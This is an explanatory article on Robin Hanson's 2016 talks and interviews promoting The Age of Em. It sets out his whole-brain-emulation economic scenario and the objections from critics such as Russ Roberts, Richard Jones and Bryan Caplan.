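# Robin Hanson's 2016 talks and interviews on The Age of Em

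## The book and the 2016 tour

*The Age of Em: Work, Love, and Life When Robots Rule the Earth* is a book by the American economist Robin Hanson, which Oxford University Press published in 2016. It describes what society might be like if the first machines as capable as people were copies of human brains run on computers. Hanson spent most of that year explaining the idea, in person and on air, to undergraduates, investors, futurists, effective altruists and a lunch audience at a Washington think tank.

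A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to respond to inputs as that brain would. "Em" is Hanson's word for a working whole brain emulation, which he treats as a person and a worker. De novo AI is AI that people program or train without copying a particular human brain. When the science journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, asked Hanson for a sound-bite explanation, he answered with an analogy from old computers. A programmer who needs an old program on a new machine can watch what the program does, guess how it works and write a new one. She can also write an emulator, which makes the new machine look like the old one to the old software, and then run the program unchanged without understanding it. De novo AI corresponds to the newly written program, and an em corresponds to the old program running on the emulator.

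### Hanson and the 1994 paper

In 2016 Hanson was an associate professor of economics at George Mason University in Virginia. He was also a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's research group on humanity's long-run prospects, and held that post until the institute closed in 2024, according to George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson*. *Is This Economist Too Far Ahead of His Time?*, David Wescott's (2016) profile in the Chronicle Review, a magazine for academics, is the fullest account of his life from that year. Hanson was born in Chicago in 1959 to devout Baptist parents and came to economics late. He took master's degrees in physics and the philosophy of science, then moved to Silicon Valley to pursue hypertext and artificial intelligence after reading a paper on each that stayed with him. He spent nine years as a research programmer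 at Lockheed and NASA, much of it on AI. He felt that nobody took his ideas seriously because he had no doctorate, so at 34, with two small children, he quit and enrolled in social science at the California Institute of Technology.

His first detailed account of ems, *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), dates from about the start of that doctorate. In it, he guessed that designing a mind from scratch might prove one of the hardest tasks people ever attempt. If so, computers would match the brain's raw computing power well before anyone knew how to program them to think. Meanwhile, brain scientists might manage the more modest task of building a good-enough model of how each small unit of the brain, such as a synapse or cell, changes state as other units act on it. If someone then took a brain apart, recorded every unit's state and connections, and assembled the models in the same pattern,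 the whole should respond as the original did. Hanson called the result an "upload" and compared making one to porting software to a new platform, which a programmer can do without understanding the software.

The economics in the paper follows mostly from uploads' ability to copy themselves. Hanson pictured an upload who works as a contract lawyer and is indifferent to being copied. She might agree to a copy as long as it could earn enough to find life worth living. If wages were well above that minimum, the copy could even borrow the price of its own brain and body and repay the loan from its earnings. Copying would therefore continue until the wage fell to about the least she would accept. This could happen even if most uploads refused to reason this way, because a few who did could fill the market. A large fraction of all contract lawyers would then be copies of one woman.

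Hanson's prediction assumed that nobody would forcibly prevent the copying of uploads, and he allowed that a large family of near-identical workers might do badly in trades that prize creativity. He also expected total wealth to rise even as wages fell, so he advised people to accept uploads, or at worst tax them, rather than try to delay or segregate them.

The 1994 paper already contains much of The Age of Em, including the tiny bodies. It describes a human-shaped robot about 7 millimetres tall whose mind runs about 260 times faster than ours on about 16 watts. By 2016, in Wescott's description, the height was two millimetres and the mind ran 1,000 times faster than ours.

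Futurists had long discussed the idea before it reached a university press. Ray Kurzweil's website reprinted *If Uploads Come First* in 2001. In 2008 Bostrom and his Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg published a technical "roadmap" to whole brain emulation, and the book draws heavily on it. Hanson gradually changed his vocabulary, and in one later talk he introduced his subject as "whole-brain emulation, also known as uploads". He had also explained it to economists on the podcast EconTalk in January 2011. The book added breadth. An early outline in *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) has thirty chapters, with sections on cooling, city auctions, swearing and suicide.

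### When the book came out

That same outline gives March 2016 as the publication date, while other pages say May or June. The March date was evidently a plan, since the page calls its table of contents "tentative". Advance announcements give May, including BGSU's *When Robots Rule the Earth*, for a talk at Bowling Green State University in Ohio. The bookseller Abbey's lists 19 May.

The official release date was 1 June 2016, which has better evidence than 19 May. Once the jacket was finished, Hanson told his blog readers that the book would come out on 1 June in Britain and "a few weeks later" in the United States. NetGalley's listing for reviewers, *The Age of Em* (2016), has the same date. Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, wrote on Econlib on 1 June that "Today is the official release date". The 19 May date may be when stock first shipped, though that is a guess. American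 buyers do not seem to have waited long, because Hanson had a box of copies for sale in Washington on 7 June.

### The tour

Hanson did most of the promotion himself. He told Wescott that his advance was $1,000. He had sent a draft to 500 intellectuals, academics and futurists for comment, and he printed 1,000 cards to hand out at the more than 75 talks he was giving. Some talks came well before publication, including one that Hanson (2015) announced for 24 November 2015 in *Age of Em in Amsterdam*. The best guide to the interviews and broadcasts is his own list, George Mason University's *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, which includes appearances on late-night radio and the Russian channel RT in January 2016 and on the economics podcast Economic Rockstar on 18 February.

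In March he went to Europe for nine days. Hanson, in *Me in London, Oxford, Istanbul*, listed six talks, all but one on the book:

- 19 March: London Futurists, at Birkbeck College
- 20 March: King's College London, on "Effective Altruism, Betting, Robots, & More" (the exception)
- 21 March: the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, at lunchtime, and the Thalesians, a quantitative finance group, in the evening
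- 23 March: a Future of Finance conference in Oxford
- 25 March: Boğaziçi University's human resources summit, near Istanbul

His post gives no year for the Birkbeck talk, but The Kurzweil Library's notice *Work, Love, and Life When Robots Rule the Earth, with Robin Hanson* (December 2015) advertised it for the following 19 March, so the year was 2016.

The tour was busiest in June. According to the press list, in the four weeks after publication Hanson appeared on the publisher's podcast, BBC Radio Wales, two podcasts about economics and policy, an investing podcast and a television programme hosted by the columnist Moisés Naím. He also gave several written interviews.

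In the middle of this came the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, where Hanson spoke at 11 a.m. on Tuesday 7 June. The date comes from his fellow speaker, Ronald Bailey, in *Ronald Bailey Comments on The Age of Em at Cato Tomorrow*. Bailey, who writes for the libertarian magazine Reason, used his comments to ask whether ems would resist erasure, as he recalled in *Ronald Bailey and Robin Hanson Talk Robot Overlords at Cato*. About 45 people came, by Wescott's count, some of them for the free lunch. Hanson sold one book. (Cato could not take credit cards.)

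He also gave a seminar at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a research group on technology and business. The exact date is uncertain, but the group's editor, Paula Klein (2016), called the seminar "recent" in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, published on 7 July.

In August, Hanson went to California. Meetup (2016) advertised a reading at the Octopus Literary Salon in Oakland on 3 August, with sliding-scale admission at the door. On Sunday 7 August he spoke at the effective altruism movement's main conference. EA Global (2016) lists his talk, "Predicting the Future of Technology", at 5:40 p.m., at the end of a day that included sessions on the risks of advanced AI and on concrete problems in AI safety.

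The autumn talks are easier to place because most hosts were institutions. On 27 September he spoke at Fall for the Book, a festival on his own campus, and C-SPAN broadcast the recording on 30 October, which probably gave him one of the tour's larger audiences. On 17 October he debated Caplan at the Soho Forum, whose *2016 Events* (2016) page gives the motion: "Robots will eventually dominate the world and eliminate human abilities to earn wages." On 19 October he gave a Future of Humanity Institute seminar in Oxford, for which Oxford Martin School's *The age of Em* (2016) advertised a "baseline scenario" covering topics from cooling to war. On 27 October he lectured in Tempe, Arizona. Like many hosts, the Arizona Cancer and Evolution Center saw him as combining science fiction with fact, and it listed the talk as *2016 Sci-Fi Meets Sci-Fact Lecture with Dr. Robin Hanson* (2016).

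### What the hosts wanted

Economics and investing shows covered growth rates and wages, but also subjects further from economics. Economic Rockstar's *Robin Hanson on The Age of Em* covers an economy that doubles every month instead of every 15 years, the labour market, and whether humans would sink back to the bare subsistence that Thomas Malthus predicted. The same episode also covers teleportation and Hanson's plan to have his head frozen. Trend Following Radio (2016), a podcast for investors, covered the singularity, robots taking over and slavery. On the political economy podcast that Ricochet distributed, the advertised question was what it would be like to live with robots who might be "vastly superior to us intellectually".

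At MIT, Klein pointed out that even some very astute AI researchers, there and elsewhere, tended to promote people and machines working together, and she asked whether that was still an option in the world Hanson described. She also asked whether governments took him seriously. He said the book was too new for world leaders even to have heard of it.

Futurist groups needed less persuading that brain copying was worth discussing, so they could go straight to the details of em life. The Kurzweil Library's notice for the London talk listed mind speeds, body sizes, immortality and religion as topics. Some of the audience at Cato also used futurist terms already. Wescott heard talk of Matrioshka brains (computers built around a star to use its whole output) and of living in blocks of "computronium" (matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible).

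Rationalists, the online community devoted to clearer reasoning, already knew Hanson from his blog, Overcoming Bias. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (Slate Star Codex, 28 May 2016) was among the earliest reviews. In it he wrote that he had said his first "No way! Impossible!" to a Hanson idea around 2008 and that few people had since influenced his thinking more. Rationalists and the effective altruists who overlap with them cared about forecasting methods and ethics. The links for one interview, on the podcast site Fountain, lead to explanations of the Malthusian trap and the "repugnant conclusion", the claim in population ethics that a large enough number of lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller number of very good ones. A world of countless ems on minimal pay obviously raises the question of whether that claim is true.

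The Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks, had a different worry. Its interviewer opened her 2016 review, *Robin Hanson on The Age of Em*, with the theme of choice and the scholars who keep insisting that people have a say in their future. Hanson's book fits that theme awkwardly because it describes what is likely to happen if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it.

The general press mostly wanted a forecast with a date on it. "Economist says uploaded brains will take over all jobs within 100 years" was Business Insider's headline on 3 August. Horgan was more careful and asked outright whether the book was a prediction or a thought experiment. Hanson's answer fell somewhere between the two: the scenario might never happen, but any scenario with at least a one percent chance deserved a book, and ems met that standard. Horgan also asked about politics, war and whether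 Hanson yearned to be an em himself. (He would love to see their world, he said, but was already too old to found one of its successful clans.)

### How academics saw him

Wescott's profile, published on 16 October near the end of the tour, is the best evidence of Hanson's standing in universities. Wescott called him "not quite an academic pariah". Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, called him "truly a unique thinker", and Bostrom thought him perhaps the most original thinker in the social sciences. The physicist Max Tegmark asked why scholars may study the world of 100 years ago but not that of 100 years from now, and Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at MIT, wanted more colleagues willing to go against prevailing views.

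These commentators were friendly to Hanson. Bostrom ran the institute where Hanson held his Oxford affiliation, and Hanson listed Brynjolfsson among those who wrote blurbs for the book's jacket. They praise his originality and his courage in working on the far future, but none of them says that ems are likely in the remarks Wescott quotes.

Hanson attributed the cool reception elsewhere to academics' tendency to "clump" on the same few topics. He told Wescott that existing research makes more of the same respectable and that journals reward difficulty over insight, but that "there are important silly subjects." He put the chance of all his predictions coming true at less than one in a thousand, and his conditional estimate was that the analysis would be useful in 30 percent of possible futures. He was also hedging in his choice of work, using a three-year grant from the Open Philanthropy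 Project to study what happens if machine learning reaches human level before ems do.

The sharpest criticism in the profile comes from Hanson's lunch companions at George Mason. John Nye said that Hanson's fondness for generalizations led to both good ideas and crazy ones. Caplan had praised the book on Econlib as a new genre of "hard social science fiction" but complained of claims "that range from speculative to insane". In the profile, he told Hanson that colleagues would forgive one eccentric interest, but that Hanson had seven or more. Hanson replied that he was rolling more dice, which gave him more chances for one to come out right, and Nye said there was also "more of a chance it's crazy."

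## The scenario as Hanson presented it

Hanson called his forecast a baseline scenario, meaning the simplest one that follows from standard theory and a single assumed change, which is that someone learns to make ems cheaply. He spent most of the rest of his talks and interviews trying to work out the consequences with ordinary physics and economics. Future Thinkers' *Robin Hanson*, the transcript of a futurist podcast that George Mason University's press list dates to 6 July 2016, is a good example.

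### Three technologies

Making an em would take cheap computers that can run many processes in parallel, a very fine scan of a particular brain, and a computer model of each type of brain cell. The scan and the models would fit together as in the 1994 paper. Hanson thought that none of the three technologies was close in 2016, but that all of them could be ready within roughly a century.

Hanson told Future Thinkers that the computer industry was too large for anyone to speed up much. Scanning was a small field that money could speed up, but he expected it to be ready first anyway. Researchers had already scanned a mouse brain at a resolution he called remarkable, though still a little too coarse, and a human brain is about 1,000 times bigger. The early method would destroy the brain. Technicians would freeze or otherwise fix it, slice off a layer, scan the layer beneath and repeat.

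Cell models were the hardest of the three technologies to forecast. Nobody knew how many types of brain cell there are, and Hanson admitted that modellers cannot tell how close they are to a good model until they have one. Because ems need all three technologies, the "within a century" estimate is uncertain. He thought it was too early to start a company. He expected that perhaps ten years before ems became feasible, investors would start spending billions for a chance to make trillions.

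When Horgan asked how engineers could emulate something that scientists cannot explain, Hanson said that explanation comes in degrees. Engineers would need to know how each cell type processes signals, but not why the cells together produce thought. He assumed that the first ems would be black boxes in this sense. Their makers could copy, erase, speed up or slow down an em, and make a limited set of small adjustments, but could not redesign it. Ems would therefore stay psychologically human, so what economists and psychologists know about people would still apply to them. Hanson ended his forecast when someone learns to rewrite minds, because he had no comparable theory for what would come next.

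### Why wages fall

The wage argument relies on ordinary supply and demand. Employers put workers on the most valuable tasks first, so as workers become more plentiful, each additional one is worth less than the last. Today the supply of people grows slowly, which keeps the value of an additional worker high. But once somebody has trained an em, another copy costs only the hardware, energy and cooling to run it.

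Anyone who copies an em profits as long as one more worker adds more value per hour than an em costs to run. Each copy lowers the value that the next worker adds, so copying stays profitable until that value equals the running cost. Ems then earn a subsistence wage, which just covers the cost of keeping a worker going. Economics Detective, an economics podcast that interviewed Hanson in June 2016, likewise described the value of em labour as falling to the marginal cost of running an em.

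Euvie Ivanova, one of the Future Thinkers hosts, asked why ems would not work only a few hours a week once solar power and efficient chips made them very cheap to run. In the scenario, cheaper hardware lowers *c*, so more copies are made and the wage falls too. Hanson said this depends on demand for labour continuing to slope downwards to very low wages, and he acknowledged that some people had questioned that assumption.

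His reason was that trillions of workers would have to share roads, buildings and machines that had not multiplied in proportion. In a textbook production formula, which is not Hanson's own example, if labour earns two-thirds of all income, a thousandfold rise in workers with everything else fixed cuts the wage to a tenth. If everything else also rises a thousandfold, the wage does not fall. The argument therefore requires that ems can multiply faster than the wealth they work with, as Hanson acknowledged. He argued that for most of history population kept up with wealth, and most people lived near subsistence. In his account, wealth grew faster than population only in the last few hundred years, because people got much better at producing goods while having children no faster than before.

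As in the 1994 paper, this would take only a few willing people, and Hanson now put the number at a few dozen.

Mike Gilliland, the other host, asked whether an em economy could be socialist. Hanson replied that supply and demand were an economist's "first cut" and that regulation could move wages away from the level they would set. He imagined rules strict enough to raise em wages tenfold, which would have to be global and backed by intrusive monitoring to stop black markets. Even then, he thought the result would look more like the world in his book than like ours.

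### From 15 years to a month

Hanson started his growth forecast from the history of doubling times, or how long an economy takes to double its output. He divided human history into growth modes, long eras in which the doubling time stayed roughly steady.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | |
| Farming | 1,000 years | 250 times |
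| Industry | 15 years | about 67 times |
| Ems (forecast) | 1 month | 180 times |

The next jump falls between the two earlier ones in size. The new doubling time would be a little under three months if growth sped up only as much as it did with industry, and about three weeks if it sped up as much as it did with farming.

An economy that doubles every 15 years grows about 4.7 percent a year. One that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold in a year and nearly 17 million-fold in two. Hanson usually said the age of em would last a year or two, because past eras had each seen a roughly similar number of doublings and he expected the next to do the same. In a later version of his talk, a keynote in Provo, Utah, that the Mormon Transhumanist Association dates to 8 April 2017, he said that 20 doublings was about as far as he would project. At one a month, that many doublings would take 20 months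 and multiply the economy about a million-fold.

In the Provo talk, Hanson also estimated how abruptly the era would begin. Each earlier transition took less time than the economy needed to double under the old mode of growth, so the next should take less than 15 years, and he suggested ten or fewer.

Two past jumps are not much evidence for the size of a third. Hanson gave Future Thinkers a separate economic reason to expect faster growth. If someone built a second Earth, people included, total output would double. If someone doubled only the machines on this one, output would rise by much less, because there would be no extra people to use them. Farmers could raise more people and animals but were short of land. Industrial economies can make machines quickly but are short of people, so they have had to grow mainly by innovating. Ems would remove that shortage, because factories could make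 workers as well as machines. The economy could then grow for many doublings by making more of everything, with somewhat less innovation per doubling than before. This is a good reason to expect faster growth if ems arrive. Hanson said that standard theory made a doubling time of a month plausible, but the derivation he showed in Provo was based on the past jumps.

### A thousand years in one

Ems could run at different speeds, and Hanson's best guess for a typical one was 1,000 times human speed. A typical em would then experience 1,000 years in one calendar year, or 2,000 in two. The Future of Life Institute's review gives a thousand years for two calendar years, which implies 500 times human speed.

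Hanson arrived at 1,000 times human speed by weighing how fast jobs change against how long a mind can keep learning. An em who runs too slowly learns a trade and then finds that the economy has doubled and the job has changed. Hanson thought a mind could work for perhaps a subjective century before it became too inflexible to learn, so an em would want to fit that century into one doubling. At that speed, a one-month doubling lasts about 83 subjective years, which is close to a century.

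The other problem is distance. People take about a tenth of a second to react, and in that time a light signal can reach anywhere on Earth, so two people in virtual reality need not notice how far apart they are. Hanson said an em running at 1,000 times human speed would notice delays beyond about 40 kilometres. Much faster ems would notice them when talking to others across their own city. Ems could still run at up to perhaps a million times human speed, but the cost would rise in proportion to the speed.

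The typical em would experience a more stable world than ours, because the em economy would double once every 83 subjective years, while ours doubles every 15.

### Copies at work

Most ems would be copies of a few hundred humans. Employers would start with people at the peak of their careers, but Hanson expected them to turn quickly to promising children, who could adapt better to em jobs. Early scanning would destroy the brain, so someone would ask parents for permission to scan their child this way. He called that "a pretty dramatic conflict" and advised his listeners to think about where they stood on it.

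At any moment, most ems would be what Hanson called "spurs", copies that last a few hours and then end or retire. Spurs would be common because they do more work for the same running cost. An em who lives through a whole day might work for 8 to 12 hours and rest for the other 12 to 16. A copy made at the start of the day, when the em is fresh, can work for a few hours and stop. It spends nearly all of its existence working, which makes it two to three times as productive. The original does not learn from the copy's experience, so spurs suit tasks where learning matters little. A spur could write a report before it ended, or go into an archive in case someone had questions later, but Hanson did not think ems would be able to merge memories.

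Economics Detective illustrated this with an em plumber who makes 99 copies of himself each morning. The copies do 99 jobs while he relaxes on a simulated beach, and at the end of the day he deletes them. About 99 percent of the computing goes into plumbing, yet every copy remembers a life of leisure followed by one day of work. In the later Provo talk, the plumber makes a thousand copies, each doing a two-hour job, and only one of them continues to the next day.

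Hanson predicted that ems would come to accept ending copies this way, having tried it many times. In 2017 he compared it to attending a party after taking a drug that would keep you from remembering the evening. You could spend the party thinking that you were about to die, or that you would carry on tomorrow without remembering it. He expected ems to take the second view because it would help them get along in a competitive world, whether or not it was philosophically right.

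Physically, an em would be hardware in a rack, in one of a few very dense cities. Today, traffic limits how large a city can usefully get. Ems could meet by sending data to a shared virtual room, so Hanson thought their cities could grow much larger before crowding outweighed the benefits. Much of the economy would go into supplying this hardware with power, cooling pipes, structural supports and communication lines, just as subsistence farmers mostly produced food, clothes and shelter.

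Most em jobs would be desk jobs in virtual reality. A splendid office would cost about as much to simulate as a grimy one, so ems could work in splendid offices, provided the views were not too distracting. Their leisure settings could be more spectacular. Hanson also expected friendships, love affairs and office politics to continue. He thought a city could be staffed entirely by copies of one man called George, but that other ems would find this creepy. He expected most work teams to have only one copy of any person.

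An em whose mind had become too inflexible could retire by slowing down. At one percent of its working speed, it would cost one percent as much to run.

### What happens to everyone else

Ordinary humans would all soon have to retire. When Klein asked at MIT whether people and machines might work together instead, Hanson said it depended on how different they were. People and traditional software differ so much that each can be better at many tasks, but an em is so similar to a person that if it is much better at some jobs, it is probably better at nearly all of them.

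However, humans would start out owning all the capital, which would grow with the economy. An investment of $1,000 that doubled every month along with the economy would grow to about $4.1 million in a year if the owner spent none of the returns. Humans as a group would get rich very fast, but people who had lived on their wages and had no investments would not share in the gains.

Hanson therefore advised people to own something besides their ability to earn, or to have insurance. He told Klein that the change could take as little as five years once it began, so people should prepare early instead of waiting for clear signs. In the Provo talk, he said more bluntly that those without assets, insurance or some arrangement for sharing would run out of money and starve. He expected some societies to protect such people and others not to, as had happened in the past.

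Hanson thought ems would probably let humans keep their property, for the same reason that workers today do not kill pensioners and take their savings. Both groups rely on the same institutions, and an attack on one group's property would threaten everyone else's. He was more worried about what would follow the age of em, though he did not claim to know what that would be.

### Forecast or thought experiment

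When Horgan asked whether the book was a prediction or a thought experiment, Hanson gave his one percent standard, which was part of a larger plan for studying the future. Because nobody knows which disruptive technologies will arrive, or when, he thought scholars should define many scenarios and apply standard theory to each, while betting markets estimate how likely each technology is. He reasoned that if the future deserves a hundred books, one of them can be about ems. On this account, the book is a conditional forecast of what would happen if ems came first. Hanson argued separately, and much more loosely, that they might.

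This explains why he could tell Horgan that the scenario might never happen and tell Klein that he was describing "a likely scenario". It also makes the forecast hard to test, because if ems never arrive, nobody will find out whether he was right about their wages.

The book begins with physics and computing, moves on to economics and ends with sociology and psychology. Hanson told Future Thinkers that he trusted the later subjects less, partly because he knew them less well and partly because they are a patchwork of small theories that may hold only in societies like ours.

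Hanson also tried to describe the scenario without endorsing it. "I'm not advocating for this world," he told Klein. The Age of Em calls its forecast a "no-action baseline" that can help people decide what to change, in a passage quoted in the Future of Life Institute's review. He thought he could claim expertise about what was likely to happen, but not about what should happen.

### The pitch to different audiences

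The main figures stayed much the same between audiences, but different parts of the scenario needed explaining. On Economics Detective, the host introduced ems by saying that his phone could emulate a 1990s games console, and could then talk about marginal cost and a "rentier class" of human investors without much preparation. The February episode of Economic Rockstar covered land, capital and slavery, and why space colonization would have to wait because of its opportunity cost. If a trip to Mars takes a year, the money spent on it could have grown 4,096-fold at home. When Hanson returned in June, Economic Rockstar's *The Age of Em by Robin Hanson* (2016) introduced him with the book's sales description, including its suggestion to train one em and "copy it a million times".

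Covel (2016), the host of Trend Following Radio, listed reversible computing, virtual reality and the future of democracy among the topics. He did not list portfolios, though Hanson's advice about assets was an obvious selling point for investors.

With futurists, Hanson spent longer on the economics. He told Future Thinkers that people interested in future technology tend to know a fair amount of physics or computing but not much social science, and he spent much of the first half of that interview explaining supply and demand. The hosts then moved on to whether we live in a simulation and why nobody has found aliens. The Mormon transhumanists, who combine their religion with an interest in transforming humanity through technology, raised notably fewer moral or religious objections than other audiences, Hanson wrote in *Mormon Transhumanists*.

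The later, shorter TED talk, *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?* (Hanson, 2017), left out the history of growth modes. Hanson said only that the em economy would grow about a hundred times faster than ours, which means doubling in a little under two months. He replaced the supply-and-demand lesson with three facts about ems: they behave like the humans they copy, they need real resources to survive, and they are poor. He told the audience that anyone who was not at least a bit disturbed was not paying attention, and that if they still disliked the em world after learning more about it, they should work to change it.

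## Objections from interviewers and critics, and Hanson's replies

Some of the objections Hanson met in 2016 predated the book. The economist Russ Roberts had raised two of them on his interview podcast, EconTalk, in an episode released on 3 January 2011 (Econlib, 2011). Hanson does not seem to have returned to the show to discuss the book. The episode list in PlayPodcasts' *EconTalk* includes nothing with him between January and the end of October 2016.

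### Roberts's doubts

Hanson described his disagreement with Roberts in the blog post *Roberts On Robots*. He had argued, as in his 1994 paper, that a good enough model of a brain's parts and their connections must reproduce what the whole brain does. Roberts replied that this assumes the brain is only its physical parts. He said that, as a religious person, he could imagine the brain also having something that nobody can observe.

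Hanson's argument is enough for his forecast unless something unobservable, such as a soul, changes what people do. If a soul affects what a lawyer says, a model of her cells will get some of it wrong, and engineers would find out when they switched the model on. If a soul has no visible effect, an em lawyer would still do the work and push down legal wages, though whether she felt anything would remain an open question.

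Roberts also doubted that wages would fall. Hanson thought Roberts would agree that a flood of cheap supply lowers the price of computer memory, but Roberts was reluctant to say the same of labour and did not think that plentiful cheap immigrants lower wages. Hanson then asked him to imagine trillions of immigrants waiting offshore, all willing to work for a dollar an hour, and argued that wages would fall to a dollar if a country let in everyone who wanted to come. Roberts answered that some kinds of labour are complementary, meaning that more workers of one kind make another kind more valuable. Extra cooks, for example, might make a good restaurant manager more valuable. Hanson accepted this but still thought wages would probably fall overall.

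Complementary workers gain only as long as the newcomers cannot do their jobs. An employer could copy the best restaurant manager as easily as the best cook, so this effect would mostly protect workers whose customers insist on a biological human. One commenter on Hanson's post pointed out that wages had not seemed to fall when machines replaced muscles or computers took over clerical work. But those machines left people plenty of other work, and ems, by assumption, could do nearly all of it.

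### Richard Jones on feasibility

On 4 April 2016, Roberts interviewed Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield and author of Against Transhumanism, who argued that brain uploading is much less likely than its supporters suggest. Jones had set out the argument at length in *Your mind will not be uploaded*, on his blog Soft Machines. He was confident that nobody alive at the time would be uploaded. He doubted that anyone ever would be, but was much less sure of that.

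Jones expected scientists to map every connection in a human brain eventually, perhaps within decades, although the only complete map when he wrote was of a worm with about 300 neurons. The human map would come from a dead, sliced brain, so it would leave out the cells' electrical state and what their molecules were doing. The equations for a synapse also contain numbers that vary between synapses and change as the brain processes information. Without understanding the molecules, a modeller would have to measure those numbers for every synapse.

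Jones compared the brain with the processor in a phone. Engineers can predict what a processor will do without tracking its electrons, because they designed its circuits to switch cleanly between states despite small physical differences. Nobody designed the brain, so he saw no reason to expect a similar digital layer in it. A single protein molecule can act as a logic gate by changing its activity when certain chemicals are present, and cells processed information this way long before neurons evolved. He concluded that the brain's basic unit of information processing is the molecule, and that no foreseeable computer could simulate a brain at that scale. More tentatively, he suggested that quantum randomness in molecular motion might make uploading impossible even in principle.

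Jones reviewed Hanson's book and returned to the subject that August in *Could We Upload A Brain To A Computer* (2016). He mentioned the em scenario and called uploading a great premise for fiction but a poor basis for talking about the future. He thought it distracted people from the technologies they need now.

Hanson first dismissed the review as "generic skepticism". When Jones complained on Twitter that this was an argument from authority, Hanson answered the technical points in *Reply to Jones on Ems*. He wrote that evolution does produce modular designs, which is why bodies have organs, and that some chips can be rewired while they run, as brains are. Randomness is easy to simulate, he argued, and most people who think ems are possible already expect scans to record a lot of chemistry. If molecular detail ruled out a working model of the brain, it would also rule out models of muscles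 and lungs. He added that any signal processor has to keep its signals separate from most of its other physical details, so a modeller needs to copy only the few quantities that carry the signals. As proof, he cited the 200,000 people with artificial ears.

Hanson is right that evolution alone is a weak reason to think the brain cannot be modelled. Artificial ears are weaker evidence than he suggested, because they give the nerve a cruder signal than a healthy ear does and the wearer's brain learns to interpret it. An em would have to reproduce the part that does the learning, and nobody knew how many quantities per synapse that would take. Hanson and Jones were also closer on timing than they sounded, since Hanson thought ems might take a century and Jones's firm "no" applied only to people already alive.

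Scott Alexander had also written in his review that brain simulation was very far off. In Slate Star Codex's *Links 6/15* (2016), he offered new support for this, citing Derek Lowe's article about an old video game microprocessor. Alexander took it to show that modelling a system part by part does not yet work even on a simple chip. But the study Lowe was discussing, by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, began with a working simulation of the chip. The simulation was built from images of the chip's wiring and could run Donkey Kong. The failure was in neuroscientists' usual methods for working out how such a system functions. This is quite good evidence for Hanson's claim that people can copy a system without understanding it, although the chip has the digital layer that Jones thinks brains lack.

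### Is an em conscious, and is it you?

Lorimer (2016), in *books in brief*, warned that some readers "may stop right there" when they find that the book assumes brain equals mind. Hanson tried to avoid the issue. He wrote in the book that people who discuss ems usually ask whether an em is conscious or "is it me?", but that he would instead ask what kind of society ems would live in.

By 7 June, the day of the Cato event, Caplan had posted a ten-point critique on Econlib, which began by saying that Hanson "only pretends to dodge philosophy of mind". Caplan, who does not think ems would be conscious, argued that someone who was really neutral about whether ems are people would give half the book to biological humans. In another Econlib post, he estimated that Hanson had given them about 2 percent.

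Hanson called this a complaint about language and emphasis. He said that a book that kept replacing "people" with "machines that act like humans" would be hard to read, and that very little happens to biological humans in the em era. In *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, Caplan called the second claim bizarre. On Hanson's own account, humans would become fabulously rich people of leisure almost overnight, and Caplan wanted to know how happy they would be, how many children they would have and what would happen to religion and politics.

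Caplan is right about the humans. The omission hardly weakens the forecast about ems, though, because wages and rents depend on what ems do. Whether ems feel anything matters much more for judging whether their world would be good.

Tom West, a commenter on the critique, objected instead that anyone able to emulate a brain would know enough to remove self-awareness and keep the intellect. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a "self-awareness" part that could be removed while the rest kept working. West agreed but said that nobody is close to emulating a brain either, and that researchers with an endless supply of ems to experiment on would learn quickly. This is a serious problem for Hanson, since most of his account of em psychology applies only while ems remain unmodified. He needs ems to remain black boxes for the whole age of em, which could be 1,000 or 2,000 subjective years of research.

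Hanson mostly answered the question of whether an em would be you by predicting what ems would believe, which is that the end of a short-lived copy is only a loss of memory. The same answer would apply to Bailey's question at Cato about whether ems would resist being erased. This prediction is plausible, since employers would presumably stop copying anyone who panicked, but it doesn't help a person decide whether to have her brain sliced up and scanned.

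### Would ems be slaves?

Caplan doubted that ems would be the recognisable people Hanson described. He asked why employers who could copy anyone would not choose the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. He also asked why employers would not motivate ems with hunger, pain and the threat of death. Hanson had written that pain must be a poor motivator because modern employers hardly ever use it. Caplan answered that modern workers would quit, and he pointed to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit, feared execution and built a bomb quickly.

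Caplan gave the full argument on Bet On It. Most people would not see ems as human, so the law would not either, and humans would choose which brains to copy and how to treat the copies. Slave owners sometimes had reason to offer rewards because they could not tell how much a slave could produce. An em's owner could find out by running a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, then hold all the others to the same standard. Ems chosen for docility would be unlikely to rebel, so the arrangement would last. He thought this would be a great outcome for humans and harmless to ems, who would feel no more pain than "paper in a paper-shredder".

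Hanson replied that most people in history were not slaves, even when competition was strong, and that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine physical work. He thought the best guide to ems was the few hundred most productive people in the world today, and asked who believed torture would make them more productive. Caplan wrote that he believed it would if they were not free to quit.

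Caplan told Hanson to read the economics of slavery, and Hanson did and summarised it in *The Future of Slavery*. Some owners controlled a slave's pain, actions and income completely, which suited galleys, mines and cotton fields. Others let slaves make many of their own decisions and keep some of what they earned, or treated them more like debtors. These looser arrangements were more common in complex jobs, where motivation matters and sabotage is easy. Hanson expected most em jobs to be complex, so he thought full control would usually be inefficient.

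Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, wrote that some of Hanson's statements about slavery were simply wrong and others contestable, and quoted the passage on how common slavery had been. Hanson had said that slaves were a minority in the American South, at about 10 percent of the population. They were a minority, but the 1860 census counted nearly a third of the population of the slave states as enslaved.

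Hanson also argued that because early scanning would be destructive, the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment or be murder victims. But he conceded that if slavery were legal, one productive enslaved em could supply copies for a whole slave sector. This makes the first point less reassuring, because a few captives could fill the labour market as easily as the few dozen volunteers in his wage argument.

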